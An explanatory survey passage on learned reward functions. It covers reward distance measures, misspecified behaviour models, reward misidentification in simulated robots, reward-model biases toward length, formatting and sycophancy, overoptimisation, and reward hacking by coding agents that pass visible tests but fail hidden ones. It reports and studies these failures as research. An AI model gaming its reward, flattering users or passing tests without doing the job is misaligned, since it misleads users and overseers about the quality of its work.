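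*Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison*, or EPIC, comes from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). It first converts each reward to a standard form, which *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) writes as

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)].

S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn independently at random, and E is the average over those draws. If someone shapes R with a potential, the first term changes by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and the changes in the other three terms cancel this exactly. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over many random moves, and the distance is

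√((1 − ρ)/2).

Correlation ignores scale, so rewards that differ only by scaling and shaping have a distance of 0. Uncorrelated rewards have a distance of 0.71, and opposite rewards have a distance of 1. Computing the distance doesn't require training a policy. In the 2020 experiments, the distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted how well policies trained on the learned reward performed, even in environments not used for learning.

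The result depends on which states and actions one samples. For the earlier weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), the correlation step alone gives ρ = 1 and a distance of 0 on the training answers, where both features are equal, so a researcher who sampled only from the training data would report a perfect match. On answers where the features vary independently with equal variance, ρ is 0.71 and the distance is 0.38.

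*STARC* (2023) introduced a family of measures that also account for what actions do in a particular environment. The version that Skalse and Abate use replaces each reward with the one that has the smallest sum of squares among all those that shaping and S′-redistribution could produce from it, then scales the result to length 1. The distance between two rewards is half the straight-line distance between their scaled versions. It is 0 exactly when both rewards rank all policies the same way in that environment, and 1 when they rank them in opposite ways. A reward under which all policies are equally good is 0.5 away from any reward that distinguishes between them.

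Skalse and Abate reject EPIC for their own analysis because it doesn't ignore redistribution. Two rewards that rank all policies identically in a given environment can have an EPIC distance close to 1, which is misleading if the robot stays in that environment. But the STARC distance between the two rewards on the slippery grid is 0 when computed for the slippery floor and 1 when computed for the dry floor, so the distance of 0 is reassuring only if one knows the floor will stay slippery.

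Neither measure can be used alone to detect a wrong learned reward, because each needs a second reward for comparison. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used EPIC to grade rewards computed by CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a description. This was possible because each task had a goal state and a known true reward for reaching it. There is no formula for the true reward of a helpful answer or considerate driving. One can still compare two learned rewards. A large distance would mean that at least one is wrong, but a small distance might only mean that both make the same mistake.

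### When people don't behave as the model assumes

The discussion so far assumes that the expert follows the behavioural model built into the algorithm. A behavioural model specifies the policy a person would follow for each possible reward. Real people don't follow any of the standard models exactly. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how wrong the model can be before the inferred reward is wrong too.

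Let f be the model of behavior the algorithm assumes and g the one people actually follow. If the true reward is R\*, the algorithm observes the policy g(R\*) and returns some reward R for which f(R) = g(R\*). The model f is robust to misspecification with g if every such R is equivalent to R\*. "Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The definition also requires that the algorithm would succeed if f were correct, and that people never produce a policy that f rules out.

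The assumption that people act optimally is not robust to any error, but the Boltzmann model is much more robust. It leads to a reward with the right optimal policies whenever people take the best actions more often than any others in every state, however their mistakes are distributed. This guarantee fails if someone habitually takes the second-best action. Under the stricter standard, the Boltzmann model is robust only to a wrong value of β, the parameter for how often people make mistakes, and the maximum-entropy model is robust only to a wrong setting for how randomly people act.

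None of these models tolerates a wrong discount factor. Suppose an agent can go straight to its destination or stop somewhere on the way, and consider two rewards:

| | Direct trip | First leg, to the stop | Second leg, to the destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Reward 2 | 7 | 100 | −100 |

With γ = 0.9, the trip with a stop is worth 10 under Reward 1 and 100 − 0.9 × 100 = 10 under Reward 2. An algorithm that uses γ = 0.9 can't distinguish the two rewards, because they differ only by potential shaping. But if people discount by 0.95, the trip with a stop is worth 100 − 95 = 5 under Reward 2, and the direct trip is better, while under Reward 1 the stop is still worth making. Economists' estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so an error of 0.05 is easy to make.

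In 2023 Skalse and Abate required exact equivalence, and they expected a slightly wrong discount factor to lead to a similar ranking of policies. A year later they tested this using the STARC distance and found no such guarantee. In any environment where actions make some difference, even a tiny error in the discount factor gives a worst-case distance of at least 0.5, which is as far from the truth as a reward that ranks all policies equally. The example in the table also works with a true factor of 0.901 instead of 0.95 if the rewards are larger. Rewards of 9,010 and −10,000 for the two legs still give 10 at 0.9, but they give 0 at 0.901.

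The 2024 paper proves the same for a wrong model of what actions do, however small the error. It also shows that two people can behave almost identically and still have rewards that are far apart. In the simplest case, the two have very weak, opposite preferences and both act nearly at random. This matters because algorithms have to estimate a policy from a limited number of demonstrations.

These are all worst-case results, so a single bad pair of rewards is enough to defeat the guarantee. An algorithm that favours small rewards would be unlikely to return 9,010 and −10,000 when 10 and 0 fit just as well. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this, and suggest that ruling out contrived rewards in advance might restore some guarantees. If a reward can be non-zero for only one move, for example, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best. But whoever chooses the restriction must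 be sure it doesn't exclude the true reward, which requires some of the knowledge about what matters that the demonstrations were meant to supply.

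## Rewards that predict well but rest on the wrong features

In the example of the correct answer and the confident one, a reward that fitted every comparison in the data still ranked two new answers wrongly. That example had two features and no network, but in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed that trained networks can fail in much the same way. They call this problem reward misidentification. The learned reward predicts held-out comparisons well, but a policy that optimises it scores poorly on the true reward. The usual cause is a spurious feature, which correlates with the true reward in the training data but does not determine it.

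### Other failures that look the same

Three other faults can produce equally bad behaviour, and each needs a different repair.

The reward may be badly written. In Booth and colleagues' study, one participant's reward led the agent to keep drinking and never eat. The mistake did not come from data, and anyone could find it by adding up the reward's four numbers over an episode.

Sometimes the learned reward is good, but the training algorithm fails to find a policy that scores well on it. Tien and colleagues saw this with Half-Cheetah, the simulated running robot. A policy trained on the reward learned from their largest dataset had a true return of 1,237, while a policy trained on the true reward had 3,447. But the learned reward ranked the two policies correctly, with the better one scoring 816 and the worse one 191. Longer or better-tuned training would probably have helped.

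In goal misgeneralisation, the policy learns the wrong aim even though the reward is right throughout training. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) mentions the video game CoinRun, where the agent has to pick up a coin that is always on the right. Agents can learn to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Correcting the reward can't fix this, because the reward was already for the coin.

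When a policy trained on a learned reward performs badly, researchers can check whether the reward is at fault by using it to score both that policy and one they know to be good. A misidentified reward gives the bad policy the higher score. In a test environment, researchers can easily get a good policy by training on the true reward.

### Three simulated robots

Tien and colleagues ran their main experiment on three tasks. In Reacher, an arm with two joints must move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

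The researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward, replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones, and recorded 324 attempts. They compared every attempt with every other, giving 324 × 323 / 2 = 52,326 pairs, and used the true reward rather than human judgments to pick the better attempt in each pair. From these pairs, they trained a network with two hidden layers to learn a reward. The network's input contained all the information needed to calculate the true reward. They then trained a new policy on the learned reward for a million steps.

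The table gives averages over three runs. The test pairs came from 60 separate attempts.

| Task | Test pairs predicted correctly | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward | Learned reward's score for each policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 and 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

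The first number in the last column is the score of the policy trained on the learned reward. It is higher in every row, so the fault is in the reward, not in the policy's training.

High test accuracy was weak evidence of a good reward because the test pairs resembled the training pairs. Most pairs probably compared a steadier attempt with a more random one, and many features that correlate with competence can distinguish the two. A policy trained on the learned reward can behave unlike either kind of attempt, and the test pairs don't cover that behavior.

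On Reacher, the learned reward correctly scored a folded arm below a successful reach, but it gave its highest score to an arm that folded up and spun. In the recorded attempts, joint speed was weakly correlated with reward, and the network learned this correlation. If the network adds 0.01 for each unit of speed, and speeds in the data stay below 10, speed contributes less than 0.1 and rarely decides a comparison between attempts. An arm spinning at 1,000 would gain 10, which could easily outweigh the penalty for missing the target.

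The scratching robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch. The network had put too much weight on the movements of two joints.

### The spoon behind the head

Let d be the position of the feeding robot's spoon relative to the mouth, in metres along the line of approach, so that d is negative in front of the face, 0 at the mouth and positive beyond it. The true reward falls with distance from the mouth, so it should contain a term like −|d|, but the network learned something closer to d.

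| Spoon | d | Minus the distance | Learned feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front of the mouth | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm beyond the mouth | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

The two columns are identical in front of the face. Most of the recorded attempts approached from the front, so the comparisons gave the network little evidence that the reward should fall again on the other side. The learned feature scores a spoon behind the person's head higher than one at the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the head and even past it.

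The network used a relevant input, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, but learned the wrong formula for it. An engineer writing a distance feature by hand would have used the absolute value almost without thinking, because people know that a distance can't be negative.

### What makes the problem worse

Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions one at a time.

Distractor features are inputs that do not affect the true reward. On Reacher, these include the angles and speeds of the joints. Removing all the distractors greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost linearly as the researchers added them back. Removing distractors did not help the feeding robot, as expected from the table above.

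A larger network did not reliably help either. Feeding with the largest dataset was the only case where results improved steadily as the network grew. On Reacher, the largest network did worse than the smallest.

Errors in the labels also made policies much worse in ways that did not show up in test accuracy. The researchers tried a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry formula, one who gives less weight to the early part of an attempt, one who skips pairs where both attempts are poor, and one who picks the wrong attempt 10% of the time. With the Bradley-Terry judge and the judge who skipped pairs, test accuracy was at least as high as with a perfect judge. In theory, a judge with Bradley-Terry errors reveals more about the reward than a perfect one, but that result assumes unlimited data.

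Tien and colleagues measured EPIC, the distance between rewards described earlier, once on the states in the training data and once on the states that policies visited during reinforcement learning.

| Learned reward | Distance from the true reward, training states | Distance from the true reward, states visited later |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
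| Perfect labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Bradley-Terry labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |

The larger network and the noisy labels both produced a reward that was closer to the true reward on the training data but further from it in the states the policy visited. The differences between the last two rows are small and come from only three runs. The distance of 0.707 is more striking because it is the distance between two uncorrelated rewards.

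Hiding causal features from the reward network did the most harm. When the feeding robot's reward network had no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded 4.0% of the time. With that information included, a learned reward in the same comparison led to 97.3% success. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without information about the food, so that information was necessary for learning the reward but not for doing the task.

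Itch Scratching was hard even though the network received all the measurements. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The network never learned to combine these measurements. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added one hand-specified feature that indicates whether the robot has just scratched. This supports Bobu and colleagues' case for teaching important features separately.

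The experiments, all from 2022, used small networks, simulated judges and four or five tasks. They show that a learned reward can have high test accuracy and still be useless, but not how often this happens.

### Rewards that cannot train a second policy

In their main experiment, Tien and colleagues finished training the reward network before training any policy on it. Many systems instead alternate between the two. The policy improves a little, people compare its latest attempts, and the reward network learns from the new comparisons. Even if the resulting policy behaves well, the reward may still be wrong.

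McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested that conclusion in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They froze the finished reward, trained a new policy on it from scratch, and scored the new and original policies by the true reward. They call the original policy the sampler, because its attempts supply the comparisons, and the new one the relearner.

On Half-Cheetah, they varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of questions and kept the number of comparisons at 2,000. The total training budgets went up to eight million steps, and for each budget they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each reward. Samplers that trained longer performed better, but the relearners trained on their rewards performed worse.

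McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that the harm comes from the comparisons used to train the reward network. After long training, nearly all the sampler's attempts show good running, so the comparisons include few examples of how a robot gets from stumbling to running. A relearner begins by moving at random, which is the behavior the reward network has been trained on least. In a small grid world, longer sampler training did not harm relearners in this way.

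Another grid shows the mechanism more clearly. It has two rooms joined by a narrow doorway, and the agent earns its reward by staying in one of them. The sampler spends its time there, so the comparisons say little about the other room. A single reward network sometimes gave squares in that room a higher reward than any square in the right one. The sampler did well anyway, but some relearners went after these squares and ended with almost no true reward. (Averaging five networks prevented the failures in this grid.)

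The PR2's reward for pouring almonds had the same weakness. McKinney and colleagues argue that if a method's reward cannot train a new policy, the method has learned a policy from preferences, not really a reward. This matters to anyone who wants to reuse the reward with a stronger algorithm.

A later study, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), had more encouraging results. It corrects an existing reward with human feedback and then repeats the relearning test. New policies performed near-optimally in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in glucose monitoring, performance got worse when the new policy trained for many more steps than the researchers had used while repairing the reward.

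### Length and formatting

Reward models for text also learn spurious features, and several are simple enough to count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures an answer's length in characters, its paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers, and the share of its words that also occur in the question. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists overconfidence and invented supporting details, which are harder to count, among the features that raise scores in current reward models.

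Long, well-formatted answers are often also good ones, so a high score for such an answer doesn't show whether the reward depends on style or content. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) separated the two by having the same language model, usually GPT-4o, write both the correct and the incorrect answers. Each answer came in three versions: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. This gives nine combinations of a correct and an incorrect answer for each question.

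In one of their examples, about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about quantum superposition and 4.47 to a false version that replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". A longer version of the false sentence scored 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores imply that people would choose the longer false answer over the correct one 54% of the time.

RM-Bench calls a comparison easy if the correct answer has the more elaborate style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. It tested nearly 40 reward models, and a leading one scored only 46.6% on the hard comparisons, below the 50% expected from guessing.

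In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark on six more reward models or model versions, all built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and published in 2024 or 2025.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| URM | 83.9% | 73.7% | 53.7% |
| Allen Institute, from the base model | 85.5% | 73.3% | 51.0% |
| QRM | 87.8% | 73.4% | 47.5% |
| Skywork-Reward | 88.9% | 74.9% | 47.3% |
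| Allen Institute, from the chat model | 90.7% | 75.8% | 43.8% |
| Tulu 3 | 91.9% | 73.8% | 33.9% |

A reward model that ignored style would score about the same in all three columns. Tulu 3 has the best score on easy comparisons and the worst on hard ones, where it picks the wrong answer about twice as often as the correct one. The models differ by only 2.5 points when the styles match, so a benchmark of such pairs would rate them almost equal. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues added small touches of politeness to the wrong answers, which reduced Skywork-Reward's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%.

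Length is hard to call spurious, because people sometimes have good reasons to want a longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 study that weakened the link between length and reward, partly by balancing the lengths in the training data. Overall accuracy fell, and the failure rate more than doubled on questions where annotators favoured the longer answer. A learned reward has to capture when length is useful, much as the feeding robot's reward had to capture where moving forward stops being useful.

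### Scores on a broader benchmark

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests a wider range of abilities with 1,865 questions, most of them taken from real conversations and not used in earlier benchmarks. On most questions, the reward model must score the one correct answer above three incorrect ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. Models score about 20 points lower on average than on the first RewardBench.

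The best model in the published results, Skywork-Reward-V2, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at recognising answers that stay on topic and 96.7% on safety, but only 66.3% on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". An answer that breaks such an instruction can otherwise look good, so general signs of quality don't show whether it followed the instruction.

One part of the benchmark uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It tests whether the model scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than any gap among the correct ones. A model that scores "red" far above "green" would fail the second test even if it never ranked a wrong answer first.

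A reward model's benchmark accuracy is still a risky guide to how well an assistant will turn out after being trained on its rewards, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the first RewardBench tended to produce worse assistants. RewardBench 2 is a better guide, and Malik and colleagues report that its scores are a helpful signal for RLHF. But they also found that results can drop considerably when the reward model and the assistant come from different families of language models, so choosing a reward model by score alone isn't safe.

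### Flattery

Sycophancy is when a model agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy. In preference data, responses that agree with the user are often correct, because users are often right. Some raters may also enjoy agreement.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions where the user suggests an answer. All five showed statistically significant sycophancy, though the four newer models showed much less than the older one. For each question, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) compares the average reward for 64 answers that agree with a mistaken user to the average for 64 that correct the user. The agreeing answers had the higher average on some questions in several benchmarks and under reward models of quite different designs.

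Written principles do not necessarily remove the bias. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) used Gemma to judge answers according to Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. It then fitted a reward with named features to these judgements, and the weight on sycophancy was positive. Naming the features made this weight visible, which it would not have been in an ordinary reward model.

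In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) planted a bias in the training data. Their training questions included the user's own guess. When the guess was right, they put "Yes, you are right." at the start of the preferred answer 80% of the time. When it was wrong, they put the phrase at the start of the rejected answer 20% of the time. They then changed these proportions in the test data. At worst, an ordinary reward model was right 47% of the time, slightly below the 49% of a model that gave random scores. The reward model was a small network on top of BERT, a language model from 2018, so the result is weak evidence of how badly a current one would do.

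### When more data helps

More data helps if it includes cases where the spurious feature and the true one do not vary together. On Half-Cheetah, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the learned reward was misidentified with 780 comparisons but not with 52,326. On Feeding, the success rate rose from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 43.7% with 7,140 and 60.3% with 52,326. The larger datasets may have included a few more recorded attempts that went past the mouth, though Tien and colleagues did not check this.

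On the other two tasks, the same increase raised success only from 4.0% to 10.0% on Reacher and from 0 to 1.3% on Itch Scratching. The largest dataset had 67 times as many pairs as the smallest, but they came from only eight times as many attempts, all produced in the same way, so the network had less to learn from than the number of comparisons suggests. With noisy labels, more data appeared to make policies worse.

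Ng and colleagues work out when data can, in principle, separate true features from spurious ones. If someone can measure the suspected feature, such as length, the data only need to vary enough with it. If nobody knows what to measure, differences between raters can help. Suppose three raters all value correctness, but length also sways the first, flattery the second and bold type the third. An algorithm can then recover correctness by looking for what all three share. The proof assumes that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of hidden factors and that the raters differ enough.

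If flattery sways all three, this method counts it as part of what people want, and more answers from the same kind of rater would not change that. The method also mistakes a taste that only some people have, such as a liking for formal language, for a bias, although an assistant that adapts to individuals should respect it.

### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

An algorithm can look for the most informative comparisons instead of collecting more of the same. Chen and colleagues built a set of small grid tasks to test this. In some of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to its goal and stops there, still water is a reliable sign of success. A learned reward based on still water would reward the agent for stopping anywhere.

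Their algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the weights of the reward network. It picks the recording whose rank would most reduce uncertainty about those weights, then asks a judge to place it in an ordered list of earlier recordings. Placing a new recording in a list of 31 takes about five questions if each question halves the remaining list, but yields comparisons with all 31.

With the same number of questions, the average true return rose from 8.7 under ordinary random questions to 17.7 in the task with lava, and from 12.9 to 18.1 in the simplest task. Most of the gain came because the reward settled on the spurious feature in fewer runs. Each task had only five runs, however, and Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. Two other methods of choosing questions were often indistinguishable from random choice, and the judges made few mistakes.

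Tien and colleagues tried a more direct approach. They took ten attempts from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old recordings, updated the reward and the policy, and repeated this 50 times. The test error stayed very low and the policies stayed poor, even though the new attempts should have exposed a spinning arm quickly by supplying the examples that the original data lacked. They call the experiment preliminary, and it may have needed more rounds or more training in each.

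Chen and colleagues' algorithm has a different limit because it chooses from existing recordings. If every correct answer in a collection is also long and polite, no choice of questions from it can show that people would prefer a short, blunt, correct answer.

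## How optimisation turns reward errors into bad behaviour

When developers fit a reward model to data, an error counts in proportion to how often it occurs, so a mistake about something rare hardly matters. The same mistake can matter much more in policy training, which searches for whatever scores highest. If the reward greatly overrates some answer or movement, policy training tends to find it even if the data contained almost nothing like it, which is how the simulated robot arm came to spin.

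### A tiny error and the worst policy

Suppose an assistant can answer a question in three ways.

| Answer | Share of the data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Vague | 49.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Invented | 0.1% | 0 | 2 |

The learned reward is exactly right for 99.9% of the data, and its average error is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002. Testing it on more data of the same kind would show almost no error. Yet the best policy under this reward invents an answer every time and earns a true reward of 0, the lowest possible.

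Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the answers the assistant gave before this training. They measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π₀(y) is the original probability of answer y (here its share of the data) and π(y) is its new probability. If the policy maximises the average learned reward minus λ times the KL divergence, the solution is

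π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ).

With λ = 1, the correct answer has a weight of 0.5 × exp(1) = 1.359, the vague one 0.499 × exp(0.5) = 0.823, and the invented one 0.001 × exp(2) = 0.007. Dividing by the total gives the invented answer a probability of 0.3%. The table shows what happens as the penalty gets weaker.

| λ | Probability of inventing | Average true reward | Average learned reward | KL divergence |
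|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.1% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 4.5% | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| 0.2 | 21.5% | 0.76 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| 0.1 | 97.8% | 0.02 | 1.98 | 6.66 |

Weakening the penalty helps at first because the assistant gives fewer vague answers. As the penalty weakens further, the assistant mostly gives the invented answer, and the true reward falls sharply. The learned reward increases with each row of the table, so a developer who could see only that column would choose the last row.

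The rarity of the invented answer protects the assistant less than one might expect. The invented answer becomes more likely than the correct one once exp(1/λ) exceeds 500, the ratio of their shares, which happens when λ falls below about 0.16. If the invented answer were a thousand times rarer, that threshold would fall only to about 0.08.

### When a low error is enough

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, worked out when a low average error guarantees a good policy. They divide the error by the range of the true reward, and scale regret from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. They call a data distribution safe, for a given error ε and regret L, if every learned reward with an average error of at most ε leads to a regret below L. The definition assumes the agent finds an optimal policy for the learned reward.

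If the data include every action in every state, however rarely, some ε is small enough to make them safe. It is sufficient that

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 · (range of J / range of R) · min D · L,

where R is the true reward, J is the expected return of a policy and min D is the share of the rarest action in the data. In the example with three answers, the agent makes a single choice, so the bound simplifies to 0.71 × 0.001 × L. To rule out the worst policy (L = 1), the average error would have to be below 0.0007, and it was 0.002. The bound is fairly tight. Raising the invented answer's reward from 0 to 1 would make it tie with the correct answer, and that costs an average error of only 0.001.

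The guarantee is impractical because it depends on the rarest action. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a question has about 16 billion possible two-token answers. At least one of them must have a share below one in 16 billion, so the guarantee would require an average error below about 0.00000000004, which no developer could measure, let alone achieve.

Fluri and colleagues also consider a developer who fixes the acceptable average error, ε, in advance. The data are then unsafe whenever some bad policy sticks to states and actions that together make up less than ε of the data. A learned reward can be far too high there and still have an acceptable average error if it is perfect everywhere else. No data can be safe if there are at least 1/ε bad policies (100 when ε is 1%) that have no states and actions in common. The data can't cover all of these policies well, because their shares cannot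 add up to more than 1.

Lukas Fluri's online summary of the paper gives the example of a harmful request that a chatbot could answer in many styles, such as different languages or with a cat emoji in place of every space. The comparisons may teach the reward model to penalise the harmful answer in ordinary English. But some other style will be nearly absent from the data, so a high reward for the harmful answer in that style would barely raise the average error.

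### What a penalty changes

A penalty for departing from the original policy gives a weaker guarantee. If the data cover everything, the error is small enough, and the original policy wasn't already the best available under the penalty, the trained policy has lower regret than the original. Training then improves the assistant, but perhaps not by much.

Fluri and colleagues prove that, for a fixed reward error, data that cover a worst-case policy thinly enough are unsafe, however strong the penalty. They prove a similar result for RLHF, where the assistant's original policy produces the answers that people compare. Here the data are unsafe if, for every question, the original policy gives some bad answer a low enough probability.

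The three answers show why an assistant that rarely gives bad answers isn't safer. With λ = 1, the invented answer needs a learned reward of about 11.6 to reach a probability of 98%, which means an average error of 0.012. If its share were one in a million, it would need a reward of about 18.5, but the average error would be only 0.00002. As an answer gets rarer, the reward needed to overcome the penalty grows slowly, while the effect of that reward on the average error shrinks quickly.

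These are worst-case results, so a single terrible reward function makes the data count as unsafe, even if no network would ever learn it. It would be strange for a network to learn a reward of 18.5 for an invented answer from data in which nothing else exceeds 1. Real training also stops well short of the optimal policy. Lukas Fluri acknowledges that deep learning usually does better than the worst case, and that nobody yet knows how many real failures arise this way. He calls the results weak evidence that current methods aren't mature enough for high-stakes uses.

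Fluri and colleagues found that, for training without a penalty, the data are safe exactly when the shares in the data satisfy a set of linear inequalities. But computing these inequalities requires the true reward, which the developer does not have.

### Measuring overoptimisation

Overoptimisation means optimising a learned reward so far that the true reward falls while the learned one rises, as in the last rows of the table. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of it in language models. Paying people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its score the gold reward. They used this model to judge 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these judgements.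 They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the smaller reward models.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Its KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n−1)/n, or 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10.0 for the best of 60,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold reward well:

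best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, best-of-n would peak at d = 2 with a gold reward of 1, which corresponds to choosing from about 147 answers. Choosing from 22,000 would give d = 3 and a gold reward of only 0.75. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions on larger values, up to n = 60,000.

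Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier, because the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

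Random noise in the learned reward can't explain why the true reward falls under optimisation. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting high-scoring answers then selects partly for lucky noise, so the true reward rises on average by only half as much as the learned reward, but it keeps rising. For it to fall, the errors must follow some other pattern, such as getting worse among the highest-scoring answers.

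*Chasing the Tail* (2025) analyses that pattern mathematically. In the paper's model, errors among the best answers have by far the largest effect on the outcome. A reward model that misjudges those answers can look acceptable while the KL divergence is small, but the policy's win rate then collapses as the divergence grows. Measuring the divergence does not reveal the error, because in the paper's model it is the same whether the reward is right or wrong.

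*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) constructs a case in which training on a mixture of true acceptability and a spurious feature lowers the share of answers that people would accept.

### How much more data buys

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of more data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They repeated the experiment on a larger scale, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and training reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on M of its comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each trained model, they drew up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions and found the n at which best-of-n sampling gave the highest gold reward.

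The highest gold reward grew roughly with √(log M). If it were exactly proportional, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only 40%. For the smallest model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Because log M fit almost as well, the slow growth is much more certain than the square root. The pattern also held, with a slightly looser fit, for noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones.

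Aouad and colleagues also derive a limit on the possible gain in true reward,

Δ ≤ σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the KL divergence allowed, σ is the spread of true rewards among answers, and p is the fraction of all answers that suit a given question. Whichever of K and the logarithm is smaller sets the limit. Allowing more divergence than the data support brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation. On this account, ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by about log 10, or 2.3.

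The derivation assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. But reward models are useful because they generalise to new answers, and the experiment required this because the test questions were not in the training data. The close fit is therefore encouraging but doesn't confirm the theory's explanation. The researchers also used no human judgements, trained no policy, and used the gold reward to find each peak. A developer without a gold reward would know only roughly when to stop optimising.

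### Whether abler agents do worse

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high measured reward by exploiting a flaw in the measure, without achieving what the designers intended. The three-answer example suggests that stronger optimisers will do more of it, because a weak one may never find the invented answer. Experiments from 2022 supported this. Researchers varied the size of the agent's network, how finely it could control its actions, the noise in its observations and the length of its training, and found that more capable agents often achieved a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward. In some cases, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain level of ability and the true reward dropped sharply.

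Later results are mixed. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and they expected the larger one to overoptimise faster. Both reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between learned and gold reward.

Most of the recent evidence comes from programming tasks, where the reward is usually based on automatic tests rather than a learned model. A program can pass the tests without doing its job, much as a wrong answer can get a high score from a reward model. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a parser for a data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the instructions required. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but models with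 lower scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, failed more of the hidden ones.

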